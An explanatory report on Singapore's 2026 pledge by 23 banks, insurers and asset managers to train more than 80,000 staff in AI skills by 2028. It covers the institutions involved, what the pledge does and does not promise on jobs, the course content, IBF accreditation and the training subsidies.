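# Singapore's pledge to train 80,000 finance staff in AI skills

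## Singapore's finance sector and how it trains its workers

Twenty-three banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms pledged on 24 September 2026 to train all their staff in Singapore, more than 80,000 people, in basic AI skills by 2028. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, announced the pledge at an industry awards dinner. According to Xinhua's *Singapore finance sector to train 80,000 staff in AI by 2028* (2026), his aim was better careers for Singaporeans and a more productive workforce. Bloomberg, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家, presented the pledge as a way to reduce the danger AI poses to white-collar jobs. These aims are separate, since a bank can become more productive while employing fewer people.

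### The size and growth of the sector

Gan (2026), in *Keynote Speech By Mr Gan Kim Yong*, told students in May that finance contributes about 14% of Singapore's GDP and employs around 200,000 professionals, more than 80% of them locals. The 23 firms therefore employ roughly two in five people in the sector.

Singapore built its finance sector partly by inviting foreign firms in. *Keynote speech* (Gan, 2024) traces the sector's rise from the Asian Dollar Market of the late 1960s, through the removal of foreign exchange controls in the early 1970s, to the 1990s, when the government let more foreign banks operate. By 2024 the country had more than 2,500 licensed financial institutions. The signatories named in *23 financial institutions commit to train 80,000 Singapore staff in AI skills* (Tan, 2026) include the three big local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, and the foreign firms Goldman Sachs,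 UBS and Schroders. The foreign firms' head offices in New York, Zurich or London may decide how many people work in Singapore, whatever local management has agreed with the government.

The sector was still adding jobs in 2025. The deputy chairman of the financial regulator said that year that its workforce had grown by more than 40,000 over the previous decade, with locals taking nine in ten of the net new jobs (Chee, 2025, *Speech*; the count excludes holding companies). In 2023, when high interest rates were holding back the economy, finance added 4,800 jobs, and 85% of the increase went to citizens and permanent residents. From 2021 to 2025, the sector added an average of 4,200 net jobs a year, with all the gains going to locals, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore’s financial sector grew 4.3% in 2025, created 4,200 jobs annually*.

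Output grew faster than headcount. Tan (2026), in *Singapore AUM up 10.1% at S$6.7t as MAS eyes competitiveness push*, reported growth of 4.3% in 2025, down from 6.8% in 2024, and an average of 4.6% a year over the five years. An extra 4,200 jobs is only about 2% of a workforce of 200,000, so output per worker was probably rising by 2 to 3% a year. The government wants more productivity growth. In his 2024 speech, Gan said future growth would have to come from productivity because an ageing population and falling birth rates meant the local labour force would grow much more slowly. A government that expects to run short of workers has less reason to fear labour-saving technology than one with high unemployment, though individual workers can still lose their jobs to it.

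Net job figures also don't measure how many people lost their jobs. If a bank closes 300 posts in payments processing and opens 300 in wealth management, the net change is zero, even if none of the processing staff got the new jobs. The figures stop at the end of 2025, nine months before the pledge.

### Who does what

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and financial regulator, and is also responsible for developing the sector. *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* (Chia, 2026) covers all three roles. Gan chairs MAS alongside his ministerial posts, and Chia Der Jiun is its managing director. MAS administers the Financial Sector Development Fund, which pays for some training. It also encourages banks to adopt AI and supervises how they manage the risks. In one speech, Chee announced a hub where firms share successful uses of AI and a plan to consult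 on guidelines for AI risk.

The Institute of Banking and Finance (IBF) is a non-profit industry body. *Opening remarks* (Chia, 2024) describes how its role has changed. IBF began in 1974 as a training institute, supported by MAS and the banks' association. In 2001 MAS appointed it to run the examinations people must pass before doing licensed financial work. In 2005 it became the national accreditation and certification agency for finance, and during that decade it stopped teaching to set standards for others. Since 2018 it has also offered career advice and run schemes that move staff into new jobs.

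IBF accredits courses from outside training companies and in-house courses from financial firms, using a skills framework it developed with the industry. A bank can therefore use its own IBF-recognised courses to meet part of its training commitments. In *Uplifting Skills, Upbuilding Talent*, IBF's 2026 annual report, Chia counted about 1,600 accredited courses from 195 firms and training providers. More than 76,000 people took part in IBF-recognised programmes across all subjects in 2025.

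Far fewer people have changed jobs through IBF than have trained through it. Its Career Conversion Programme, which retrains mid-career staff for new or redesigned roles, has reached about 5,600 people at 68 firms since 2017. In September 2024, Gan said that more than 5,500 people had already benefited from reskilling. If the two counts measure the same thing, which is not certain, the programme added very few people in the year or more that followed. IBF has shown that it can train large numbers of staff, but moving people out of shrinking jobs is slower and more expensive.

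The managing director of MAS, the financial regulator, also chairs IBF, which decides which courses count towards the pledge. OCBC's chief executive, who also chairs the banks' association, is vice-chairman of IBF's council. Of the eight signatories that Tan named, six (DBS, OCBC, UOB, UBS, AIA and the stock exchange operator SGX) had an executive on the council in May 2026. The council also included officials from MAS and the state skills agencies, and a senior union leader. Council members are unpaid and must declare their interests.

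This arrangement probably helps to get people trained, because a bank has good reason to release staff for a course when its regulator asks. It is less useful as a check on quality, because MAS wants banks to adopt AI, the banks want IBF to recognise their courses, and both help to direct IBF. IBF's counts of people trained are best read as attendance on approved courses. They don't measure how much anyone learned or whether the training helped them keep a job.

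The National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) is Singapore's union federation, and it also runs a network of professional associations. In finance, it works through a cluster of unions for financial and professional services. Its training arm, NTUC LearningHub, has worked with IBF to shape AI courses for finance staff (IBF, 2026). NTUC also offers firms a grant through Company Training Committees, which management and union set up together.

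Employers act through seven industry associations, which The Edge Singapore lists as one each for banks, financial advisers, general insurers, life insurers, investment managers, securities firms and financial technology companies. Together they represent more than 800 firms, which employ over 70% of the sector's workers, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *IBF与23家金融机构推AI劳动力协作平台 助逾8万员工掌握关键技能*. This reach matters for smaller firms, which are less likely than DBS or UBS to have their own training departments.

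The newest institution is the Skills and Workforce Development Agency, which opened on 1 July 2026. The government formed it by merging SkillsFuture Singapore, which handled adult training, and Workforce Singapore, which helped people find work. The merger undoes an earlier split. In *Speech at Second Reading of Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA) Bill*, Tan (2026) recalled that the government had divided a single agency in two a decade earlier so that the skills half could work more closely with universities and polytechnics under the education ministry. The new agency sits under the Ministry of Manpower, and the education ministry shares oversight.

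The agency serves the whole economy, but IBF handles much of the work for finance. Workforce Singapore had appointed IBF to run career conversion schemes for the sector, and the new agency is working with IBF on a guide to redesigning finance jobs. One reason for the merger was that the system had become hard to use. In The Straits Times' *Firms must plan for workers as they transform* (2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong conceded that the number of schemes and training providers could be confusing, even overwhelming.

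### The tripartite approach and the 2024 memorandum

In Singapore, "tripartite" describes arrangements in which government, employers and unions work out labour policy together. A recent national example is the Tripartite Jobs Council, which the manpower ministry, NTUC and the national employers' federation agreed to form in April 2026. The Ministry of Manpower's *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council* lists the council's tasks as supporting firms that adopt AI, training workers (with extra help for occupations at risk) and raising public awareness of AI. Finance has its own tripartite committee, which guides IBF's work.

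The government has money and can commission studies of how jobs are changing. Employers decide which AI tools to buy and can give staff time to train. Unions can persuade members that a course is worth taking. Chee asked union leaders to do this, arguing that none of the three could manage the change alone.

Singapore tried this approach before generative AI. In 2019 MAS and IBF studied how data analytics and automation would affect finance jobs. IBF and several large firms then moved affected staff in consumer banking, operations and insurance into redesigned jobs or roles in growing demand. In 2024 Chia and Gan both described this as acting before the jobs disappeared. Neither estimated how many of those staff would have lost their jobs without the help, so the episode is better evidence that firms and IBF can organise such moves than that the moves saved jobs.

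On 16 August 2024 NTUC, IBF and the seven associations put their cooperation in writing, in a memorandum of understanding on two trends, sustainable finance and generative AI. NTUC (2024) set out four strands of work:

- telling more firms and employees what the official studies of changing jobs had found;
- coordinating training, mentoring and coaching across the sector;
- helping firms to redesign jobs, with NTUC's committees and grant behind them;
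- giving employees career advice, training and help in finding a new post.

The last strand deals most directly with job losses. It commits the parties to put retraining and redeployment first. If people lose their jobs anyway, the partnership is to help the firm handle this responsibly, with clear communication and adequate support for those affected. So the signatories foresaw that some jobs would go. But NTUC's account mentions no limit on dismissals, no number of people to redeploy and no penalty for a firm that dismisses staff without trying these first. The unions gained a role in the process, and possibly earlier warning of job losses.

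The parties strengthened the memorandum on the day of the 2026 pledge. The Business Times' *23家金融机构承诺到2028年为八万名新加坡员工提供人工智能技能培训* reported that they would also pool anonymised workforce information to spot new needs sooner. This could be one of the more useful additions if the firms share timely figures on hiring and departures, because a union can do little about retraining if it learns that a department is shrinking only when the dismissals begin.

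### What can happen to a job

Ministers tend to describe the effects of AI in terms of tasks. At a bankers' dinner in June 2026, Gan said that AI would automate some tasks, that some roles would be redesigned and that new ones would emerge (NTUC, 2026). AI can affect the workers themselves in several ways, and the evidence on the pledge makes sense only if one distinguishes these effects.

A graduate trainee at UOB is working on a system to automate a repetitive task that staff have done by hand. It uses generative AI to extract environmental and social data on companies.

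Augmentation means a person keeps the work and does it faster or better with AI. Relationship managers at Bank of Singapore, who look after wealthy clients, use an AI tool to draft reports on where a client's money came from, and Chee said preparation time had fallen from ten days to one hour. This is also an example of automation, since the tool does most of the drafting.

Job redesign means changing the tasks and responsibilities that make up a job, in this case because AI has taken over some of them. For example, a bank clerk who used to process routine payments might instead check the AI's output and deal with the exceptions. The Straits Times' *80,000 to get critical AI skills training* describes a similar change for operations staff. The insurer Prudential has already been training 11 compliance and technology security employees for wider roles that include AI governance.

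In Singapore, retrenchment means dismissal because the employer no longer needs the job. Chia's annual report for IBF describes a compliance manager who lost his role at UBS in a restructuring in early 2025, after nearly eight years there. He later found a job at the insurer Manulife with help from IBF's advisers. Nothing in the story links the restructuring to AI.

Attrition means staff resigning or retiring. If ten of a bank's 100 payments clerks leave in a year and the bank does not replace them, the team shrinks to 90 without any retrenchments.

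The same AI tool can lead to any of these outcomes. When a report takes an hour instead of ten days, a private bank can ask each relationship manager to serve more clients, as Chee expected, but this works only if the bank attracts enough new clients. Otherwise, it can do the same business with fewer managers, reducing their number through retrenchment or, more quietly, by not replacing those who leave. Training affects how well managers use the tool much more than how many managers the bank wants.

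When a firm shrinks through attrition, much of the harm falls on people it never hires, many of them new graduates. A pledge to train existing staff doesn't reach them, but MAS and IBF have separate schemes for them. In May 2026 Gan said that MAS and IBF had worked with around 20 financial institutions to offer more than 1,000 internships and traineeships over the following year.

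## What the 23 firms promised

The 23 firms made three commitments on 24 September, only one of which has a number and a date. They will train everyone they employ in Singapore in critical AI skills, which Lianhe Zaobao describes as AI principles and uses, prompt design and responsible use. The Straits Times reported that they will also work with IBF on ways to retrain staff for jobs that use AI, and build a stronger pipeline of young talent. According to The Business Times, Gan calls the three parts "uplift", "upskill" and "upbuild".

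### Basic training for all staff

The pledge probably covers foreigners who work in Singapore as well as locals. Tan wrote of the firms' "entire Singapore workforce", and Lianhe Zaobao of all their staff in the country. The Straits Times wrote "entire local workforce", however, and in Singapore's job figures "local" usually means citizens and permanent residents. Locals hold more than 80% of the jobs in the sector, so if the 23 firms are typical, up to about 16,000 of the 80,000 trainees are foreigners, although Gan's stated aim was better careers for Singaporeans. The reports refer to employees, which may leave out contract and agency staff.

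English-language reports give the deadline as "by 2028", which could mean the start or end of that year. Lianhe Zaobao put it at the end of 2028 at the latest, so the firms gave themselves 27 months.

The 23 firms should be able to meet this target comfortably. IBF said on the day of the announcement that more than half of the staff had already received the training, which left at most about 40,000 people. The firms would need to train about 1,500 people a month, or around 65 at each firm. More than 76,000 people took part in IBF-recognised programmes of all kinds in 2025, and at that rate training the remaining staff would take about six months.

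Staff turnover makes the pledge somewhat harder to meet. If one employee in ten leaves each year and the firms replace them all, about 18,000 new people will join by the end of 2028. Some will come already trained from another of the 23 firms, but others will need the course.

The 23 firms promised to train all their staff, and 80,000 is the number of people they employed when they made the promise. If they cut jobs, they could train fewer than 80,000 people and still keep it. For example, a bank with 4,000 staff in Singapore could cut 1,000 of them by 2028 and meet its commitment by training the other 3,000.

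It is also unclear how much the staff counted as trained have learned. According to IT之家's *新加坡主要金融机构承诺将为超 8 万名本地员工培训 AI 技能，降低潜在就业风险*, they have taken part in programmes that the industry body recognises, but this shows only attendance. The Straits Times reported that DBS had worked with IBF to give some 14,800 employees in Singapore foundational AI skills. If IBF counted all of them, DBS accounted for roughly a third of the people already trained. OCBC's head of human resources said that almost all of its staff in Singapore had attended programmes on AI, digital skills or data. That category is broader, so a course on data dashboards might qualify without teaching anyone to use generative AI. UOB reported good progress but gave no figure.

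### How the targets grew

Singapore had announced several overlapping training targets for finance over the previous year. In October 2025 the three local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, promised to train all 35,000 of their staff in Singapore for the way AI would change their jobs. IT之家 described the new pledge as a continuation of that one.

The three local banks are among the 23 firms, and their 35,000 staff make up more than two-fifths of the 80,000. The pledge added about 45,000 people at the 20 other firms. Even if the local banks had trained all their staff by September 2026, the other firms must have trained at least 5,000 people for the total to pass half.

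IBF and NTUC set the largest target in June 2026, when they said they would equip up to 100,000 finance professionals, half the sector, with AI skills over three years. They would do this through IBF-accredited courses from NTUC LearningHub. "Up to" means 100,000 is a maximum, although NTUC also called it a target. Unlike the September pledge, the June target doesn't depend on where people work, so it can include staff of small brokers and insurers that made no pledge.

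In August 2026, DBS signed a separate agreement with IBF. Carolyn Neo, IBF's chief executive, said the agreement would help workers learn essential AI skills and prepare for new or redesigned roles, and would strengthen the supply of young talent, according to Human Resources Online. The 23 firms signed up to the same three parts a month later. Neo also called DBS a "lighthouse" institution and said IBF wanted to work with more firms to spread the benefits across the industry, CFOtech Asia reported. IBF probably used the DBS agreement as a model for the wider pledge.

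At the DBS event, the minister Tan See Leng gave the example of a customer voice analyst at the bank who had taken on broader responsibilities in service quality and governance after further training (*Speech by Minister for Trade and Industry (Energy and Industry)*, Tan, 2026). One example chosen for a speech doesn't show how often training leads to broader responsibilities. Tan said training should prepare people for bigger roles as well as help them do the same job better.

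The three headline figures add up to 215,000 people, more than the roughly 200,000 who work in the sector. A UOB clerk who takes an NTUC LearningHub course could count towards all three. A DBS employee who takes the bank's own IBF-recognised course would count towards the banks' promise and the 23-firm pledge, but not the NTUC target. Without knowing who took which course, nobody can work out how many different people the targets cover. The 80,000 is the safest figure for what large employers have themselves promised.

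IT之家 called the 23 firms the first batch, which suggests that more may join. The employers outside this group are mostly smaller. The 23 firms average about 3,500 employees each. The sector's other 120,000 or so workers are spread over some 2,500 licensed institutions, an average of about 50 each, though a few are much larger.

### Retraining and young recruits

The commitment to retrain people for changed jobs is less specific. It starts with leaders, wealth managers and operations staff. Tan Nai Lun reports in The Business Times that ten private banks have committed to upskill their relationship managers, but does not give the number of managers or a separate deadline. Large banks and insurers are to work together to redesign operations jobs and work out how staff can progress from them.

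Gan said many operations staff would take on higher responsibilities in their current jobs, while others would move to a related job or to new work involving AI. In the remarks The Straits Times reported, he didn't discuss staff for whom the firm finds no suitable job.

This part of the pledge matters more for job security than the basic course, which doesn't change how many payments clerks a bank needs. A clerk's prospects depend on whether the bank has other work to offer and will pay for the longer training that work needs. Chia said at the dinner that new skills were "only part of the equation" and that workers also needed support as their jobs changed. UOB's head of human resources, Dean Tong, said the bank's next phase was to help employees adapt as jobs and skills evolve.

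The commitment on young talent responds to AI's ability to do much of the routine work from which new finance graduates have traditionally learned, such as checking documents and building spreadsheets. Gan said young people must still get the chance to build strong foundations and develop expertise. An analyst who has never valued a company by hand may struggle to spot a mistake in a valuation produced by AI.

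But a "stronger pipeline" does not commit a firm to hiring. Students in the programme that IBF launched in May with 20 financial institutions may be offered internships, traineeships or full-time jobs, depending on each firm's hiring plans, according to The Business Times' *Undergrads to get hands-on AI finance training*. A firm could therefore take part every year, give students useful experience and still hire fewer graduates than before.

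### What the Co-Lab will share

The firms also joined the AI Workforce Co-Lab, where they will study how AI is changing jobs and test ways to train people and redesign their work. IBF will share the findings with the rest of the sector. This could help a small insurer with too few claims handlers to compare several versions of a redesigned job.

How much other firms can learn from the 23 depends on what the 23 disclose. Suppose a bank uses AI to process most of its routine payments and moves 200 clerks into jobs checking the output. Other firms would want to know how long the retraining took, how many clerks passed, what they earned afterwards and how many still worked there a year later. They would learn much less from a description of the course and a few interviews with people who did well.

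Firms have reasons to withhold some of their findings. A bank that reports which tasks AI now does reliably shows its competitors where to save money and may alarm its own staff. Firms are also more likely to volunteer their successes. IBF could reduce this problem by asking them to agree on the measures before each trial and to report the results however they turn out. The press reports of the launch don't mention such a rule or say whether workers or the public will see the findings.

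The Co-Lab may still be the most valuable part of the package for finding out whether retraining works, because the 23 firms are large enough to run proper comparisons. A bank with several similar teams could redesign jobs in some of them first, then compare them with the others to see whether retrained staff did better than they would have otherwise.

### The enhanced memorandum

The same evening, IBF signed a stronger version of the 2024 memorandum with the seven industry associations and NTUC's cluster of unions for financial and professional services. Gan said the partners would focus on helping workers adapt to AI by reaching more of the industry and improving access to training and career support. They would also develop programmes for particular parts of the sector, which makes sense because a claims handler at an insurer and a compliance officer at a fund manager use AI for quite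 different things.

The memorandum covers more workers than the pledge. The associations' members employ more than 140,000 people, over 70% of the sector's workforce, compared with 80,000 at the 23 firms. But an association signing for its members doesn't commit each of them to train all its staff. At most about 60,000 people work for firms outside the associations, and they may have to find their own courses.

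The unions have a part in the memorandum and back the same three aims, but press reports describe the training pledge as a commitment by the firms. Patrick Tay, NTUC's assistant secretary-general, said the partnership meant teaching workers basic AI skills, helping them retrain when firms redesign their jobs and building a pool of young talent. The reports don't say that NTUC can hold a particular bank to its training promise.

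The partners plan to pool anonymised workforce data, which could help test the pledge if it shows how many people in each kind of job trained, changed roles, resigned or lost their jobs. But if the partners combine the figures for all firms, the data won't show which banks retrained most of their affected staff and which dismissed them.

### What the firms did not promise

Neither The Straits Times nor The Business Times reported any undertaking on headcount, such as a minimum number of jobs, a limit on retrenchments or a guarantee that staff who finish a course will keep their posts. They also reported no penalty for missing the deadline and no commitment by each firm to publish its progress. The only measure they gave was the share of staff trained through IBF-recognised programmes. IBF's page about the evening, *Celebrating Excellence 2026* (IBF, 2026), lists the award winners but gives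 no terms for the pledge.

Outsiders would also need to know which firms signed. Tan Nai Lun named only eight of the 23. JPMorganChase welcomed the initiatives in The Straits Times, but this doesn't show that it joined the pledge. IBF could make the pledge much easier to check by publishing each firm's staff numbers and training figures once a year.

Firms have reasons not to promise a number of jobs. A bank can't know how much business it will have in 2028, and a promise never to cut jobs could make a firm reluctant to create new ones. But employers could still give workers some protection with a smaller promise, such as retraining before any retrenchment caused by AI, or a guaranteed interview for other vacancies at the firm. The 2024 memorandum already put retraining and redeployment first as a general principle. A firm-by-firm promise would let a union check whether a particular employer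 had followed it.

Britain has a similar scheme with slightly different commitments. The British government launched the *Financial Services Skills Compact* (2026) on 13 July, after an industry skills body led its development. The compact asks signatories to train all their UK staff in AI and other critical skills over a rolling three-year period, and to maintain or grow structured routes into their organisations.

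A rolling period has an advantage over Singapore's single deadline, because new staff keep arriving and AI tools keep changing. Someone who took a basic course in early 2026 may find much of it out of date by the end of 2028, yet still count as trained. The British wording on entry routes is also a little firmer than a "stronger pipeline", since a firm that closed its graduate scheme without replacing it would clearly have fallen short. But a firm can keep its scheme open and admit fewer people, so this doesn't promise jobs either.

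The firms have some incentive to keep their word even without a penalty. The head of their regulator also chairs IBF, and a large bank would not want to be the one that missed a target the deputy prime minister had announced. IBF also gave workforce development awards on the evening of the pledge to DBS, OCBC, UOB and UBS, among others. This pressure works best for things IBF counts, such as completed courses, and has less influence on whether a bank lets an operations team shrink from 300 people to 200.

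### Job losses and the government's aims

The idea that the pledge would reduce job losses comes more from press coverage, such as Bloomberg's, than from officials' reported words. CNA's *Over 80,000 finance workers to get AI training by 2028* (2026) used the milder phrase "job transformation initiative" in its headline.

Gan said that AI would expand some roles and change others, and that firms must plan for their people as well as for AI. He said they should work out early how jobs will change and prepare the staff who do them. In the reported remarks, he didn't say that total employment would hold up or that everyone who trained would keep a job.

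Better careers and higher productivity may go together. Gan said AI could help relationship managers analyse information faster and spend more time with clients, and that growing wealth in Asia gave Singapore an opportunity. He said less about what would create demand for operations staff, whose work is mostly a cost that banks want to reduce. Their chances of a better career depend more on moving into different work.

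Xinhua quoted Gan as saying that the aims required "commitment and action by financial institutions", with support from the government and unions. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he also said that IBF and the government would keep providing resources and money for workforce planning, training and career transitions. Banks still decide whether to keep a clerk, but that help could make it cheaper for them to move the clerk into another job, and could help a clerk who has to look for work elsewhere.

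## What staff are taught and who pays

Lianhe Zaobao reported that the basic training covers AI principles and uses, prompt design (writing instructions for an AI tool) and responsible use, including ethics and risk management. In its 2026 annual report, IBF said that all three should draw on examples and regulations from finance.

A compliance officer who asks an AI tool to summarise a long regulation needs to know that the tool can leave out an exception or cite a clause that doesn't exist. She should ask for clause numbers so that she can check them, and keep client details out of any tool her bank has not approved.

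When a firm adopts an AI tool for one kind of work, IBF expects the staff who do that work to get further training on the tool.

### Courses on offer

NTUC LearningHub's AI Foundation for Finance Professionals course closely matches the pledge's list. *NTUC, IBF aim to upskill 100,000 finance professionals in AI* (Tan, 2026) describes it as a self-paced online course with four modules. They cover generative AI and its role at work, why AI output goes wrong, how to write better prompts, and governance, risk and responsible use. When NTUC announced the course, it expected to launch it in mid-July 2026 but gave no length or fee.

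The National University of Singapore's Asian Institute of Digital Finance (NUS-AIDF) has designed more specialised courses with IBF. NUS-AIDF's *NUS- AIDF and IBF launch new courses on responsible use of AI* (2026) describes versions for risk and compliance staff, people in charge of a particular use of AI, business leaders and ordinary users. The courses teach staff to assess the risks of an AI system and decide who is accountable for it, following a toolkit from MAS's Project MindForge. NUS-AIDF planned to offer them from the third quarter of 2026, and it too announced no length or fee.

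Some courses are short. Salmon Thrust, a training company, lists an online IBF-accredited course called Generative AI for Wealth Professionals, which it counts as four hours of professional development. If the basic course also takes four hours, training all 80,000 staff would take 320,000 working hours, or about 0.2% of the time they work in a year, which firms can easily spare.

IBF's accredited training providers include UBS, UOB and Standard Chartered, which also has its own AI literacy programme for staff. Two people counted as trained may therefore have studied quite different material.

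### How IBF recognises a course

IBF's funding FAQ, *For Individuals*, describes two schemes for recognising courses. The IBF Standards Training Scheme accredits courses that teach skills from the official framework for finance, or "future-enabled" skills useful across many jobs. The Financial Training Scheme recognises other finance courses and has less demanding requirements. The 23 firms promised to use IBF-recognised programmes, so courses under either scheme should count towards the pledge.

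Under IBF's *Course Accreditation FAQs*, a provider must first register with IBF, whose officers visit before they approve it. An outside training company needs at least a year's experience teaching finance professionals.

For the Standards scheme, the provider then submits a lesson plan, an assessment plan and all its teaching and test materials. It must also show that the course teaches at least one skill on IBF's lists, and name the expert who checked the content. The application costs S$900 per skill, and IBF usually takes 8 to 12 weeks to review it.

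An application under the Financial Training Scheme costs S$200 and takes about eight weeks. The provider must send an outline and the teaching materials, but not a lesson plan. Its trainers must have at least five years' experience in finance and three years' experience teaching it. Assessments are required for online courses but optional for classroom ones.

NTUC LearningHub's course is online, so it should have an assessment. IBF also audits providers after approving them. These checks should keep out courses that are badly planned or taught by people who know little about finance.

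Course approval periods suit AI less well than subjects that change more slowly. IBF approves most courses in the Standards scheme for five years and those on future-enabled skills for two. General AI courses probably count as future-enabled skills, since IBF's examples include data storytelling and strategies for generating content. Such a course, if approved in September 2026, could run unchanged until September 2028. The provider can revise it sooner, and IBF takes about 21 working days to process an update.

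An employee must finish the course and pass any assessment to receive a subsidy. If she drops out or fails, the provider can recover the money from her or her employer. CFTE, a company that teaches IBF-accredited AI courses, warns that people who don't finish may have to pay the full fee.

The same funding rule may also determine who counts as trained under the pledge, but neither IBF nor the press reports have explained whether it does. If it does, most people counted will have passed a test, and some will have completed a classroom course with no test. The rule can't determine whether foreign staff count, because they receive no subsidy.

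### Training for leaders, wealth managers and operations staff

Tan reported that the role-specific training will teach leaders to identify valuable uses of AI, govern them and manage the changes to their workforce. For example, the head of a claims department might have to choose between a tool that drafts letters and one that approves small claims by itself. She would also have to decide who answers for a wrong decision and what the claims handlers will do with the time they save. The leaders' pathway could affect more jobs than the other two, because managers decide which tasks to automate and whether to keep the people who did them.

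Wealth managers will study AI together with client engagement and financial advice. An AI tool can estimate how a rise in interest rates would affect a client's bonds. The relationship manager still needs to know that the client plans to buy a house next year and can't wait for prices to recover.

The operations pathway covers process improvement, handling exceptions, overseeing risk and checking AI output, according to The Straits Times' *80,000 to get critical AI skills training under S’pore finance sector’s workforce*. Suppose a bank uses AI to process 1,000 payment instructions a day, and it sets aside 40 that it can't resolve, perhaps because the name and account number don't match. A clerk handling these exceptions might find a typing error, call the client or recognise a likely fraud.

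Checking output means looking for mistakes among the other 960 payments, where the system found no problem. The system might have read S$1,500 as S$15,000, for example. If five of the 960 contain errors and the clerk checks 100 at random, she has a 58% chance of finding none. The bank would do better to check every large payment and use random samples over several weeks to estimate how often the system goes wrong. Someone who has processed payments for years will be better at this checking than a newcomer who knows only the AI tool.

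The new work is more skilled, but there is less of it. If each payment used to take three minutes, the team had 50 hours of work a day. Forty exceptions at ten minutes each and 100 checks at two minutes each take only ten hours. Unless the bank processes many more payments, it will have to find other work for most of the team or employ fewer people.

IBF calls a job "redesigned" only if it gains tasks from outside the employee's current job family. Redesign takes more retraining than augmentation. One of IBF's examples of staff who have benefited from training is Rosepriya Chidambaram of DBS, who moved from a call centre role to managing relationships with small businesses. Human Resources Online reported that DBS has trained more than 11,000 employees whose roles AI has significantly reshaped.

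### The job redesign playbook and the Ngee Ann pilot

IBF is producing a job redesign playbook for finance with the Skills and Workforce Development Agency and the Institute for Human Resource Professionals. It will give managers and human resources staff practical, non-binding guidance on changing jobs as firms adopt AI. Small firms may gain most from this, since a large bank can hire consultants to do the same work.

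IBF is also running a pilot with a centre at Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a state-funded college. The pilot combines coaching and tools for managing change with skills mapping, which compares what a person can do with what a new job requires. It is for managers as well as their staff, which is sensible because a clerk can't take on new responsibilities if her manager keeps giving her the old work.

Ngee Ann Polytechnic's *Centre for Shaping Human-First Transformation (SH1F+)* describes how the centre usually works. The centre brings business leaders, human resources staff and technology teams together to try out changes to jobs before the firm makes them. It then draws up training plans for individual employees, coaches them and regularly checks their progress. The IBF pilot may not follow all of these steps.

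The centre already works with UOB on a programme for staff who are changing roles. Its consultants identify the skills each person lacks, arrange training, coach them as they begin the new work and set measures of their competence. Ngee Ann Polytechnic's *Putting People at the Heart of Workforce Transformation* (2026) says the programme is for up to 500 employees and that early participants have moved into new roles. The polytechnic, which offers this kind of help as a consultancy service, does not say how many have moved.

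Five hundred people is far fewer than the 35,000 the three local banks promised to train. But this kind of help is much closer to what a displaced clerk needs, because it starts with a particular job and continues after she starts work.

### Places for students and graduates

IBF's Young Talent Programme for AI in Finance is much smaller than the 1,000 or more internships and traineeships that Gan announced on the same day. The Singapore Management University, which leads the teaching, has a target of 100 students for the programme's pilot in August 2026 and plans to expand it in two or three years (SMU, 2026).

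Students at Singapore's public universities can apply for the course from their second year, whatever subject they study. They begin with a one-week bootcamp and continue with classes and a project during term. Those who meet the criteria then get an internship. SMU and Nanyang Technological University give academic credit for the course, so students don't have to delay graduation to take part.

The syllabus goes beyond the basic training for existing staff. Students start with AI, financial data and prompts, then study how to manage AI risk, protect data and make systems secure and auditable. A third part covers uses of AI in compliance, operations, risk management and investment research. Teams do projects on problems from financial firms, using data from Bloomberg.

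SMU expected each participating firm to host about 20 students. The pilot's 100 students would therefore fill projects at only five of the 20 firms, unless students work on several projects. IBF appears to have more firms willing to help than students to send them, at least for the first year.

Gan described a longer scheme at UOB, a two-year programme in AI and data analytics for graduates the bank has already hired. UOB developed it with the National University of Singapore. Recruits earn certificates in AI skills and train on the job, and experienced data specialists mentor them. MAS and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state technology agency, help to fund the programme. It is worth more than an internship that may lead to a job, because its recruits already have one.

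UBS planned to take more than 30 university and polytechnic graduates as trainees in 2026, with the chance of a job at the end. DBS promised places for more than 500 young locals that year, but this figure combines management associates, interns and trainees.

Polytechnic students have a separate scheme. FF News, a financial technology news site, reported that MAS would set aside S$8 million over three years for internships, apprenticeships and other support. The scheme pays 80% of an intern's monthly stipend, up to S$1,000 a month for a year. The full S$8 million would cover about 670 year-long internships at the maximum rate. The government is also exploring new finance degrees for polytechnic graduates.

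### Course subsidies

The government pays part of the course fee for citizens and permanent residents who live in Singapore. IBF gives these rates for courses since January 2023:

| Scheme | Permanent residents, and citizens under 40 | Citizens aged 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| IBF Standards Training Scheme | 50% | 70% |
| Financial Training Scheme | 30% | 70% |

NTUC and NUS-AIDF both advertised funding of "up to 70%", but only citizens aged 40 and over can get that much. On a course that costs S$1,000 before tax, a 45-year-old citizen gets a S$700 subsidy and pays S$390, including S$90 in sales tax. A 30-year-old citizen pays S$590 under the Standards scheme. Foreign colleagues get no subsidy, so they or their employers pay the full S$1,090.

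The Standards scheme pays up to S$3,000 per person for each course. IBF lists the same limit for the Financial Training Scheme in its answers about funding, but S$500 on its training support page. The difference matters little for a short introduction to AI, but on a S$3,000 course for a 45-year-old citizen, the lower limit would reduce the subsidy from S$2,100 to S$500.

Employees who pay for a course themselves can put their SkillsFuture Credit, a government training allowance, towards the rest of the fee. The Financial Training Scheme is open only to people whose employers sponsor them. A bank that teaches its own course can claim a share of the salaries of the staff who develop and teach it.

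People who have lost their jobs get less help. IBF subsidises courses in future-enabled skills only for locals who work in finance. If a general AI course falls into that category, a clerk who loses her job also loses the subsidy, just when she may have to pay the fee herself. She can still get IBF's help with courses that teach the technical skills for a particular finance job.

### Salary support for changing jobs

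The government spends much more per person when an employee retrains for a different role. The Career Conversion Programme pays part of the employee's salary during training. According to IBF's *What is the Career Conversion Programme (CCP)?*, employers can claim up to 70% of monthly salary, capped at S$5,000 a month, for people who started training from April 2024. The rate rises to 90%, capped at S$7,500, for locals aged 40 and over and for people who have been looking for work for at least six months.

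A bank that puts a 45-year-old operations clerk on S$6,000 a month through six months of training could receive up to S$5,400 a month, or S$32,400 in all, more than ten times the largest course subsidy. The limits make the programme less generous for well-paid staff. For a 35-year-old analyst on S$10,000 a month, the bank could claim at most half the salary.

This money has conditions that the course subsidies don't. An existing employee must have worked for the firm for at least a year. The firm needs a clear plan to move her into a new or redesigned role with good prospects, at the market rate of pay. The role must use at least two new skills from the Jobs Transformation Map, the official study of how finance jobs are changing. IBF decides each case separately, and the employee must complete her training within 18 months.

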